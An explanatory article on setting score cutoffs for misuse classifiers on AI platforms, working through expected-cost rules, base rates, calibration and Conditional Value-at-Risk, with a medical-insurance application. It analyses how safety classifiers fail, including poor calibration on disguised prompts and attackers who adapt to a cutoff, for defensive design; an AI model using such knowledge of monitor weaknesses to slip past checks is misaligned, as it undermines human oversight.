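# Conditional Value-at-Risk thresholds for misuse classifiers on AI platforms

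## Scores, cutoffs and the two kinds of error

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores how likely an exchange between a user and an AI model is to involve prohibited or dangerous use. Companies that offer AI models to the public run such classifiers alongside the models, partly to keep them from helping anyone build chemical or biological weapons. The company picks a cutoff (or threshold), written τ here, and the platform acts when a score is at or above it. Raising the cutoff turns away fewer harmless users but lets more dangerous requests through.

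Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst few per cent of outcomes, can be used to choose the cutoff. As far as public documents show, no AI platform uses it this way. To judge whether one should, it helps to know what the scores are and what the usual way of choosing a cutoff already achieves.

### From an exchange to an action

Early designs scored the user's prompt and the model's reply separately, and attackers exploited this. A reply about "food flavourings" looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen that the prompt used the phrase as code for chemical reagents. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that instead takes in the whole exchange. It scores the prompt first, then scores the reply a batch of words at a time while the model is still writing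 it. The part of the system that needs the least compute is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and uses a standard formula to convert it to a number between 0 and 1.

Other classifiers return several scores. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a model that gives one score for each category of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and warns that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration as it updates the model.

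Depending on the score, a platform can flag an exchange for closer checking, use a fallback, in which a less capable model answers, or block the exchange by refusing to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback in which requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger the biology classifier go to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology that would be useful to an attacker. The consequences of a mistake depend on the action taken. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier that uses more computing. A false alarm from the probe wastes some computing but the user still gets an answer, whereas one from the second classifier leaves the user without an answer. One system can therefore need two cutoffs with quite different tolerances for error.

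### False refusals and misses

A false refusal is a benign exchange that the platform blocks or sends to a fallback. A miss is a harmful exchange that the classifier lets through. Each has a rate that depends on the cutoff:

F(τ) = the share of benign exchanges that score τ or higher

m(τ) = the share of harmful exchanges that score below τ

Lowering τ can only raise F(τ) and reduce m(τ), so improving both requires a better classifier, not a different cutoff. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false refusals because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent by rewriting the rules that define harmful content and retraining the classifier on them, so that it separated benign from dangerous requests more finely. Even then the company kept what it calls a safety margin, a band of very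 probably benign requests that it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the available trade-offs between the two kinds of error. It plots the share of harmful exchanges caught, 1 − m(τ), against F(τ) as the cutoff falls from its highest value to its lowest. As Provost and Fawcett explain in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, the lower left corner represents a classifier that never acts, the upper right corner one that always acts, and the upper left corner a perfect classifier. A better classifier has a curve that bulges further towards the upper left.

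Researchers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. AUROC can be a misleading guide to setting cutoffs because it averages over parts of the curve where no platform would operate. Overall accuracy can also mislead. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting a model reason before it judged a text raised overall accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0 per cent of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8 per cent with it.

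### The expected-cost rule

The textbook way to choose a cutoff is to put a cost on each error and pick the action with the lower average cost. Let p be the probability that a given exchange is harmful, c the cost of a false refusal and D the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the exchange is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Letting it through is a mistake with probability p and has an expected cost of pD. Blocking is cheaper when

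(1 − p)c < pD

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > c / (c + D).

The standard statement of this result is in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan's version also covers correct decisions that have costs, by subtracting them from the costs of the errors. If the two errors cost the same, the formula gives a cutoff of one half, which is the default in much software. If the costs differ, it can be right to act against the more probable reading of a case. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

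When a classifier screens for misuse of AI models, the cutoff can be very low because a miss can cost far more than a false refusal. Say that a false refusal costs $1 in annoyance and lost work, and a miss costs $1 million. The rule then blocks whenever p exceeds 1/1,000,001, or about one in a million. An exchange that is 99.999 per cent certain to be benign is still ten times over that cutoff. A cutoff that seems overcautious to users may therefore follow directly from the costs of the two errors.

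The cutoff is only as good as the estimates of c and D. Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines and get nonsense. For a misuse classifier, the natural baseline is refusal, so D should count only the harm that the model's answer adds beyond what the attacker could have done without it. Nobody knows D well, either. Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Weighted Classification*, prove the same cutoff rule for weighted errors, but point out that the right weights are often unclear and that a classifier built for one set of weights can do badly under another.

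### Base rates and calibration

The rule needs p, the probability of harm, but a classifier's score is usually not that probability. One reason is the base rate π, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains its effect with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. The fallacy is to overlook the base rate, as people tend to do.

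The base rate depends on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work estimating that malicious queries of all kinds make up roughly 8 per cent of queries to deployed models. Serious attempts to cause a catastrophe must be far rarer. No one has published a reliable figure for these, so this section uses one exchange in ten million as an illustration.

Developers cannot train a classifier on data that thin, so they give it a far larger share of harmful examples, often synthetic ones, and its scores then reflect the training mix. Elkan proves how to convert a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that harmful examples look the same in both settings and that benign ones do too. The conversion multiplies the odds by a constant. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and an exchange scores 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. At a true base rate of one in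 ten million, the odds shrink by a factor of ten million, and the exchange has about one chance in 100,000 of being harmful. A very low probability cutoff can therefore correspond to a fairly high score. For example, a probability of one in a million corresponds to a score of about 0.91.

All this assumes that the score is a calibrated probability. A classifier is calibrated if 70 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent turn out as predicted, and likewise at every other level. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine classifiers on twelve public datasets. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. The best classifier for prompts had an average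 error of 14.4 per cent and the best for replies 11.4 per cent. Most of the classifiers were overconfident. On prompts that attackers had disguised to get past safeguards, one classifier separated harmful from harmless very well but still had a calibration error of 34.9 per cent. These are older, openly available models and newer ones may do better, but errors of this size are too large for a rule that depends on a one-in-a-million probability.

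One way around the problem is to skip the probabilities and search the data directly for the cutoff that minimizes the total loss from errors. Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, compared such a search with the formula c/(c + D) and found that the search gave a lower total loss on nine of twelve datasets. Their datasets had plenty of examples of both classes, which no one has for catastrophic misuse.

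### The cost of a cutoff over all traffic

Searching for the cheapest cutoff means adding up costs over all exchanges. In the notation used here, the formula that Provost and Fawcett give for the expected cost per exchange is

π · m(τ) · D + (1 − π) · F(τ) · c.

The table below applies it to a million exchanges, with c = $1, D = $1 million and one catastrophic attempt per ten million exchanges. The error rates are invented.

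| Cutoff | F(τ) | m(τ) | Cost of false refusals | Expected cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never blocks | 0% | 100% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| High | 0.05% | 30% | $500 | $30,000 | $30,500 |
| Middle | 1% | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Low | 10% | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $102,000 |
| Blocks everything | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The middle cutoff is the cheapest of the five, and the low one costs slightly more than having no classifier at all. At these costs and this base rate, lowering the cutoff saves money as long as the slope of the ROC curve is above ten, meaning that each extra percentage point of false refusals catches more than ten extra percentage points of attempts. Going from the high cutoff to the middle one catches about 21 points for each point of false refusals, and going from the middle to the low one catches less than one.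 If D were $100 million, the low cutoff would be the cheapest, at $300,000.

The rarity of misuse also makes most flags false. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for AI agents hijacked by instructions an attacker planted in what they read. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when 2 per cent of sessions contained attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

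Catastrophic attempts would be much rarer than that. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05 per cent from a trial on live traffic, which yields 500 flags per million exchanges. If one exchange in ten million is a catastrophic attempt, there are about 5,000 flags for each attempt, and more for each attempt caught, since the classifier will miss some. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the platform does with a flag. If it blocks the exchange, 5,000 false refusals at $1 each cost $5,000, far less than the $1 million loss from an attempt that succeeds. If it sends every flag to a human reviewer, the cost per flag is higher and the reviewer may stop paying attention; Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore alarms that are nearly always false.

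The expected-cost rule already counts rare disasters by multiplying the size of each by its probability, and a large enough disaster lowers the cutoff. But the rule ignores how losses are distributed. Under the middle cutoff, about 99 in every 100 batches of a million exchanges would have no catastrophic loss and the other would lose $1 million, so no batch would have the $10,000 loss shown in the table. D is also an average, so the rule gives the same cutoff whether every miss costs $1 million or one miss in a thousand costs $1 billion and the rest cost nothing. CVaR would distinguish those two cases because it averages only the worst outcomes. However, a good-faith estimate of D already includes the billion-dollar loss, weighted by its probability, so an argument for using a tail measure has to show what else it would add.

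## Conditional Value-at-Risk and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Two investments can have the same average loss and very different worst cases. Financial firms usually describe the difference with Value-at-Risk (VaR), which regulators have written into the industry's rules. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) came later, fixes several of VaR's faults and is easy to compute. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000) gave a formula that turns finding a decision with a low CVaR into a standard optimisation problem.

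Both measures start from an uncertain loss L, such as the loss from a classifier's mistakes over the next million exchanges, and a confidence level α, typically 0.95 or 0.99. The tail is the worst fraction 1 − α of outcomes.

### Defining VaR and CVaR

VaR is the smallest loss level that L does not exceed with probability at least α:

VaR = the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ α.

If a platform's VaR at α = 0.99 is $30,000, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of losing no more than $30,000. VaR does not depend on the size of the losses above that amount, so it would be the same whether they were $31,000 or $31 billion.

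CVaR is the average loss in the tail. If no single value of the loss L has positive probability, CVaR is the average of the losses above VaR. The definition needs more care when L has a positive probability of equaling VaR, which is always the case when the model is a finite list of scenarios.

Suppose there are ten equally likely losses, of which seven are zero and the others are 10, 20 and 100. At α = 0.8, VaR is 10, because eight of the ten losses are 10 or less. The worst 20 per cent of outcomes are 20 and 100, so CVaR is 60. At α = 0.85, VaR is 20, and the tail should hold 15 per cent of the probability, or one and a half scenarios. Averaging only the losses above VaR gives 100 but covers just 10 per cent of the probability, while averaging all losses at or above VaR gives 60 and covers 20 per cent.

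In the 2000 paper the authors had avoided this problem by assuming smooth distributions. Two years later, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dealt with it by splitting the lump. They count only as much of the probability at VaR as it takes to fill the tail:

CVaR = λ · VaR + (1 − λ) · (average of the losses above VaR),

where λ = (P(L ≤ VaR) − α) / (1 − α).

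In the example, λ is (0.9 − 0.85)/0.15, or one third, and CVaR is 73.3. This is the average loss over the worst 15 per cent of the distribution, made up of the 10 per cent probability of losing 100 and half of the 10 per cent probability of losing 20. CVaR equals VaR when VaR is the largest possible loss, which happens whenever that loss has a probability above 1 − α. At α = 0.95 both measures are 100 in the example, and they would still be 100 if the probability of that loss fell from 10 per cent to 6.

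The literature uses the terms "expected shortfall" and "CVaR" inconsistently. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define expected shortfall as the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of cases and prove that it equals CVaR. Other authors had used both names for averages that do not split the lump of probability at VaR. Acerbi and Tasche also show that CVaR is the average of VaR over all confidence levels from α up to 1. CVaR therefore changes continuously with α, whereas VaR can jump. In the example, VaR jumps from 20 to 100 as α passes 0.9, while CVaR is 98 at α = 0.898 and reaches 100 at 0.9. If a firm relies on VaR, changing the confidence level in the third decimal place could multiply its reported risk.

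The choice of α still matters a great deal for CVaR. In the first of the two worlds at the end of the previous section, every miss costs $1 million. In the second, only one miss in a thousand does any harm, at $1 billion. With the middle cutoff, misses cost an average of $10,000 per batch in both. When all the losses fit inside the tail, CVaR is the average loss multiplied by 1/(1 − α), regardless of the shape of the distribution. This happens in both worlds at α = 0.99, so CVaR is $10,000/0.01, or $1 million, in each. CVaR distinguishes them at α = 0.999, where it is still about $1 million in the first world but $10 million in the second.

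### The formula and its proof

Write (L − ν)+ for the amount by which the loss exceeds a level ν, counting it as zero if the loss is smaller than ν. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[(L − ν)+] / (1 − α) }.

ν can be thought of as a reserve that a firm sets aside to cover losses. The firm pays a penalty of 1/(1 − α) dollars for each dollar of loss above the reserve, which is five dollars at α = 0.8. A larger reserve lowers the expected penalty but ties up more money. VaR is the reserve that minimizes the total of the reserve and the expected penalty, and CVaR is that minimum total.

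To see why, raise ν by a small amount h. The first term grows by h. In every outcome where L is above ν, the excess shrinks by h, and in the others it stays at zero. The second term therefore falls by h · P(L > ν)/(1 − α), and the slope of the whole expression is

1 − P(L > ν)/(1 − α) = (P(L ≤ ν) − α)/(1 − α).

The slope is negative when P(L ≤ ν) is below α and positive when it is above α. So the expression falls until ν reaches VaR, which is defined as the lowest level at which P(L ≤ ν) is at least α.

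If the loss equals VaR with positive probability, the slope jumps from negative to positive there instead of passing through zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 proof covers this case by calculating the slope on each side separately. The minimisers are the values of ν for which P(L < ν) ≤ α ≤ P(L ≤ ν), and VaR is the smallest.

We still need to show that the minimum equals CVaR. The average loss in the tail is VaR plus the tail's average excess over VaR. Outcomes exactly at VaR have no excess, so the total excess is E[(L − VaR)+] regardless of how much of the probability at VaR the tail includes. Dividing by the tail's probability, 1 − α, gives an average excess of E[(L − VaR)+]/(1 − α). Adding VaR gives the formula's value at ν = VaR.

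For the ten losses at α = 0.8, the calculation goes as follows.

| ν | Expected excess over ν | Excess divided by 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 65 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 15 | 9 | 45 | 60 |
| 20 | 8 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 5 | 25 | 75 |

The total is 60 for any ν from 10 to 20, because P(L ≤ ν) stays at 0.8 until ν reaches 20, which keeps the slope at zero. The lower end of this range, 10, is VaR. One minimisation gives both VaR and CVaR, so VaR does not have to be found first. A wrong ν is fairly harmless because the total is never less than CVaR, so the error can only overstate the risk.

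### Adding risks together

VaR can mislead badly when a firm has several risks at once. Suppose two independent bets each lose 100 with probability 4 per cent and otherwise lose nothing. At α = 0.95, each bet has a VaR of 0, because the chance of no loss is 96 per cent. A firm that holds both bets has only a 92.16 per cent chance of no loss (0.96 × 0.96) and a 99.84 per cent chance of losing 100 or less. Its VaR is therefore 100, even though the VaRs of the two bets add up to 0.

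CVaR does not have this problem. For one bet, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes consists of a 4 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing nothing, so CVaR is 80. For both bets together, it consists of a 0.16 per cent chance of losing 200 and a 4.84 per cent chance of losing 100, so CVaR is 103.2. This is well below 160, the sum of the separate CVaRs, because the bets rarely fail together.

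Acerbi and Tasche use a similar example, two risky bonds that never default at the same time, and show that a careless definition of CVaR can fail too. The bets show the same problem if we average all losses at or above VaR without splitting the lump. For one bet, VaR is 0, so the average includes every outcome and comes to 4. For both bets together, the average is 102, which makes the combination look about thirteen times as risky as the two bets added up.

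Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath introduced the idea of a coherent risk measure to rule out this kind of behaviour. Stated for losses, a measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- If one loss is never larger than another, its measured risk is no larger either.
- Adding a certain cost of $5 adds 5 to the risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks. This condition has the name subadditivity.

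VaR fails the last condition, subadditivity, as the bets show. CVaR meets all four for any distribution with a finite average loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev derive this from their formula, and Acerbi and Tasche prove subadditivity directly.

Subadditivity is useful to a company that measures misuse risk separately in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The sum of the areas' CVaRs is an upper bound on the company's total CVaR, even if the company doesn't know how the risks are related. With VaR, every department could correctly report a risk of zero while the company's overall VaR was large.

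### Choosing a decision with a low CVaR

So far the distribution of losses has been given. In practice someone wants to choose a decision x, such as how much to invest in each of several assets, and the loss L(x) depends on it. Finding the CVaR of every possible x and comparing them would be slow. Rockafellar and Uryasev's shortcut is to put L(x) into the formula and minimise over x and ν at the same time:

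min over x and ν of { ν + E[(L(x) − ν)+] / (1 − α) }.

Minimising the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula over x and ν together gives the same answer as minimising CVaR over x, because for any fixed x, its minimum over ν is the CVaR of x.

The joint problem is convex whenever the loss L(x) is convex in x. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill ends at the true minimum. If L(x) is convex in x, then L(x) − ν is convex in x and ν jointly, because subtracting ν only adds a linear term. Replacing negative values with zero keeps the function convex, because it takes the larger of two convex functions. Averaging over scenarios and adding ν also preserve convexity.

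VaR can behave differently. Suppose an investor divides a stake between the two bets above. At α = 0.95, VaR is 0 if the whole stake is on either bet and rises linearly to 50 as the split becomes even. CVaR is 80 if the whole stake is on either bet and falls linearly to 51.6 at an even split. An investor who minimises VaR therefore puts everything on one bet, while one who minimises CVaR splits the stake evenly.

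The result depends on the scenarios having the same probabilities whatever the decision. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this essential to the convexity, and attackers who respond to a classifier's cutoff would violate it. The loss is also usually not convex in the cutoff, because the platform switches abruptly from blocking an exchange to answering it as the cutoff passes the exchange's score. Convexity is indispensable when a decision has hundreds of parts, but a cutoff is a single number, so a platform can compute CVaR at a thousand candidate cutoffs and choose the one with the lowest CVaR.

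### Working from a sample

Usually nobody knows the distribution of L, and the analyst has N equally likely scenarios from past data or a simulation. The average over scenarios then replaces the expected value:

min over x and ν of { ν + [(L₁(x) − ν)+ + … + (L_N(x) − ν)+] / ((1 − α)N) }.

The kinks in the excess terms are awkward for some solvers. The remedy is to introduce an extra variable zᵢ for each scenario and write the problem as

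minimise ν + (z₁ + … + z_N) / ((1 − α)N)

subject to zᵢ ≥ Lᵢ(x) − ν and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The total to be minimised grows with each zᵢ, so at the solution every zᵢ is as small as the constraints allow. This smallest value is the larger of Lᵢ(x) − ν and zero, which is the excess. If the losses and any limits on x are linear in x, the problem is a linear program, which commercial software solves routinely. Uryasev says in his lecture slides, *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, that the method can handle more than a million instruments and scenarios.

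The ten losses are fixed, so the program's only variables are ν and the ten values of z. With α = 0.8, the divisor is 2. At ν = 10, the only positive z values are 10 and 90, so the total is 10 + 100/2 = 60, as before.

In their 2000 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on choosing a portfolio and on hedging options, which means buying or selling other assets to offset the options' possible losses. Uryasev's slides cover both kinds of test. The portfolio test assumes normally distributed returns. In that case, minimising CVaR, VaR or variance was already known to give the same portfolio if the investor requires a certain average return and that requirement binds. The test therefore checks the calculation but can't show any advantage for CVaR. The hedging test used a portfolio linked to Japan's Nikkei share index and adjusted first one instrument, then several together. Options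 have lopsided losses, so they are a more natural case for a tail measure. Because CVaR is never smaller than VaR, a portfolio with a low CVaR also has a low VaR, although not necessarily the lowest available.

### Limits on CVaR, and a test on new data

A decision-maker can also cap CVaR while minimising something else. For example, a platform might minimise false refusals while keeping the CVaR of harm from misses below a set amount. The 2002 paper proves that CVaR is below the cap exactly when some ν brings the formula's expression below it, so the shortcut still works and the solver can search for ν and the decision together. One problem can include several caps at different confidence levels, such as a tight one on the worst 10 per cent of outcomes and a looser one on the worst 1 per cent.

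Rockafellar and Uryasev tested a limit on CVaR by building a portfolio to track the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, with 30 of its stocks. They minimised the average gap between the portfolio and the index over 600 days, while limiting the CVaR of the portfolio's shortfall below the index at α = 0.9. They then checked the portfolio's performance over the next 100 days.

| Limit on CVaR | Average gap, first 600 days | Average gap, next 100 days | CVaR of shortfall, next 100 days |
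|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.72% | 2.73% | 4.89% |
| 0.5% | 1.11% | 0.86% | 2.63% |
| 0.1% | 1.48% | 0.80% | 1.89% |

Tightening the limit necessarily made the portfolio track the index less closely on the days used to choose it, because a tighter limit can only rule options out. On the new days, it reduced the worst shortfalls by more than half. The average gap also fell on the new days, but Rockafellar and Uryasev did not see that on several other datasets. In the last column, with a limit of 0.1 per cent, the CVaR on new data was 1.89 per cent, almost nineteen times the limit. Even with 600 days of data and a confidence level of only 0.9, meeting the limit on the original days came nowhere near guaranteeing that it would be met on new ones.

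The test also shows why splitting the lump matters. With the limit at 0.5 per cent, the shortfall was greater than VaR on 54 of the 600 days and exactly equal to it on 14. The worst tenth is 60 days, so the tail includes only six of the 14 tied days. Including all of them gives an average of 0.46 per cent and leaving them all out gives 0.54 per cent, while CVaR is exactly 0.5 per cent. An optimiser produces ties like these because it pushes losses down until they meet a limit.

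Instead of choosing a confidence level, one can choose a level of loss, say $1 million, and limit the expected excess over it. Uryasev's slides cite a proof that a decision optimal under a ceiling on CVaR is also optimal under a ceiling on the expected excess over some fixed level, and vice versa. The matching level depends on the problem, so one has to solve the problem to find out which dollar figure corresponds to α = 0.99.

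### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

There is another way to write CVaR, called the dual form, that involves no tail at all. Let scenario i have probability pᵢ and loss Lᵢ. Replace the probabilities with new ones, qᵢ, that still add up to 1 but may each be at most pᵢ/(1 − α). CVaR is the largest average loss that any such replacement can produce:

CVaR = max over q of { q₁L₁ + … + q_N L_N }, with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/(1 − α) and q₁ + … + q_N = 1.

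The average is largest when the worst scenario gets as much probability as it may have, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as averaging over the tail, splitting the last scenario if necessary. For the ten losses at α = 0.8, each probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. Putting 0.5 on the loss of 100 and 0.5 on the loss of 20 gives 60 again. For a single bet at α = 0.95, the probability of losing can rise twentyfold, from 4 to 80 per cent, and the average loss is 80.

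The CVaR of two losses combined can't exceed the sum of their separate CVaRs, a property called subadditivity. The short proof is essentially Acerbi and Tasche's. Under the replacement probabilities that are worst for the combined loss, its average is the sum of the two losses' averages. Each loss's own CVaR is at least as large as its average under those probabilities, because other replacement probabilities might be worse for that loss alone.

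In *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, Delbaen (2000) bases a general theory of coherent measures on sets of probability distributions like this one. Acerbi and Tasche identify CVaR with one of Delbaen's examples and add that, in a certain sense, CVaR is the main building block of every coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution.

The dual form shows why CVaR is useful when a company doesn't trust its own probability estimates. CVaR at α = 0.99 is the highest expected loss the company could face if it had understated the probability of any scenario by a factor of up to 100. For example, if the company believes a catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year, CVaR allows for the chance being as high as 1 in 1,000. The same reweighting can represent an attacker who concentrates on the scenarios with the largest losses.

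This protection has limits. If the true chance were 1 in 50, the company would have understated it by a factor of 2,000, and CVaR would not cover the error. A scenario that the company left out of its model has a probability of zero, and no multiplier can change that. CVaR also does not protect a company that estimates the probabilities correctly but greatly underestimates the loss.

### Checking an estimate against what happened

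Anyone who relies on a CVaR estimate will want to know how accurate it was. A common way to compare forecasters is to give each forecast a penalty score once the outcome is known and prefer the forecaster with the lowest average. This works only if the correct forecast has a lower expected penalty than every other forecast. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a score exists. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as its score.

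VaR is elicitable too, as long as only one loss level fits its definition. If a forecaster names the level ν and the loss turns out to be L, the penalty is ν + (L − ν)+/(1 − α), which is the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The proof above shows that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is VaR, and CVaR is that lowest expected penalty.

No score works for CVaR on its own. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, credit this result to Weber and to earlier work by Gneiting. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), Gneiting argued that an elicitable measure must have convex level sets, meaning that if two distributions have the same value of the measure, any mixture of them must have it too.

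The earlier bet shows that CVaR fails this test. At α = 0.95, the bet has a CVaR of 80, and so does a certain loss of 80. If a coin toss decides which of the two to face, there is a 2 per cent chance of losing 100, a 50 per cent chance of losing 80 and a 48 per cent chance of losing nothing. The worst 5 per cent consists of 2 percentage points at 100 and 3 at 80, so CVaR is 88. If a truthful score existed, a forecast of 80 would have the lowest expected penalty for both the bet and the certain loss. Any forecast's expected penalty for the coin toss is the average of its expected penalties for those two, so 80 would have the lowest expected penalty there as well, even though the correct forecast is 88.

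CVaR has no score of its own, but Fissler and Ziegel showed that VaR and CVaR have one as a pair. A forecaster gives both numbers, and a suitable joint penalty is lowest in expectation when both are right. Fissler and colleagues propose using this penalty to compare two forecasters with a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the difference between their average penalties is bigger than chance would explain. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that only joint estimates of the two measures can be compared this way, so a forecaster who supplies CVaR without VaR can't be included.

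How much this matters is open to argument. Testing whether a single forecaster's numbers are consistent with the outcomes is a different task from comparing forecasters, and firms had been doing it for years without any theory of elicitability. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) develops such a test, which checks VaR at several confidence levels at once. Since CVaR is an average of VaR over confidence levels, forecasts that pass at several levels in the tail are unlikely to have CVaR badly wrong. The paper also cites work by Acerbi and Székely, who define a separate property, "backtestability", and show that expected shortfall has it. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* shows that for smooth distributions one can estimate VaR first, hold it fixed, and then treat CVaR as the mean of the losses beyond it, which is elicitable.

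For a given set of scenarios, the formula still finds the decision with the lowest CVaR, whether or not anyone can score the result. The difficulty arises when two teams at a company give different estimates of the tail and someone has to decide which to believe.

For catastrophic misuse, lack of data is a much bigger obstacle to comparing forecasts than the theory is. At α = 0.99, only about ten batches in a thousand fall in the tail. If the company has never suffered a catastrophe, its recorded catastrophic losses are all zero, and the best-fitting forecast is a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 0. Until the first disaster, a team that ignored the risk would therefore get a better joint score than one that estimated it correctly.

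## How CVaR has been used to set classification cutoffs

A company that sells AI for reading medical scans can be sued when the AI misses a disease, and its insurer worries most about the worst years. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) propose that the insurer require the company to use the cutoff with the lowest CVaR, and they calculate that cutoff. Their main example is breast cancer. In the United States, malpractice payments for a missed diagnosis average close to $1 million per litigated case, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care.

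### A model with cost scenarios

The model has J equally likely scenarios, each describing the conditions in which the classifier might work for a year. One could be an ordinary year and another a year with a wave of lawsuits. Scenario j has its own cost of a false positive, c_j, and its own cost of a miss, D_j. A false positive here is a healthy patient whom the classifier flags, the medical counterpart of a false refusal. If the classifier handles N cases, of which a share π are positive, the loss in scenario j is

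S_j(τ) = N · [(1 − π) · F(τ) · c_j + π · m(τ) · D_j].

This is the expected-cost formula from the first section, except that the costs vary by scenario while the error rates stay the same. The best cutoff minimises the CVaR of the J losses.

To get explicit solutions, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki replace each score with its rank, so that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then assume that the probability of a case being positive follows an S-shaped curve, built from sines and arcsines, as its score increases. One parameter sets how well the classifier separates positive from negative cases, and the curve can represent classifiers with an AUROC between about 0.83 and 0.91. Most of their results need only the much weaker assumption that this probability rises continuously from 0 to 1 with the score.

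### The condition for the best cutoff

Write p(τ) for the probability that a case scoring exactly τ is positive. Raising the cutoff slightly lets through a thin slice of cases that the classifier used to flag. A share p(τ) of them are positive and become misses, which cost D_j each. The others stop being false positives, which saves c_j each. For each case in the slice, the loss in scenario j therefore changes on average by

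p(τ)D_j − (1 − p(τ))c_j.

Since p(τ) rises with τ, this slope rises too. Every S_j is therefore convex in the cutoff, and so is their CVaR. The classifier's abrupt switch at the cutoff doesn't break this convexity, because the model counts expected errors, which change smoothly.

At the minimum, the slope averaged over the tail is zero. That gives the main theorem:

p(τ*) = c_tail / (c_tail + D_tail),

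where c_tail and D_tail are the average costs in the worst 1 − α of scenarios. At the best cutoff, the probability that a case is positive equals the false positives' share of the costs in the tail. Elkan's rule has the same form but uses averages over all scenarios. In this model, then, CVaR leaves the logic of the expected-cost rule alone and changes only which scenarios supply the costs.

The cutoff determines which scenarios are worst, and the worst scenarios determine the cutoff. The proof handles this circularity with the dual form of CVaR. For any fixed weights on the scenarios, the problem is an ordinary expected-cost problem with a single solution. A minimax theorem then guarantees that there is a pair of cutoff and weights in which the cutoff is the best one for those weights and the weights are the worst ones for that cutoff. If scenarios tie at VaR, the weights divide the remaining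 probability among them.

A program can easily find the cutoff. It tries a cutoff, sorts the scenarios by loss and averages the slope of the loss over the tail. It then moves the cutoff down if the average slope is positive and up if it is negative, halving the search range each time.

### Why more risk aversion can raise the cutoff

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that a more risk-averse decision-maker does not always choose a lower cutoff and flag more cases. Suppose a hospital faces ten equally likely years with the following costs per error.

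| Type of year | Number of years | False positive | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | $100 | $100 |
| Shortage of supplies | 1 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Outbreak | 1 | $400 | $1,200 |

Suppose also that the classifier's scores are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaged over all ten years, a false positive costs 64 per cent as much as a false positive and a false negative combined, so the expected-cost rule flags patients whose probability of disease is at least 0.64. At α = 0.8, the tail consists of the shortage and the outbreak, and the cutoff is 6,400/9,600, or 0.67. At α = 0.9, the tail contains only the shortage, and the cutoff rises to 0.75.

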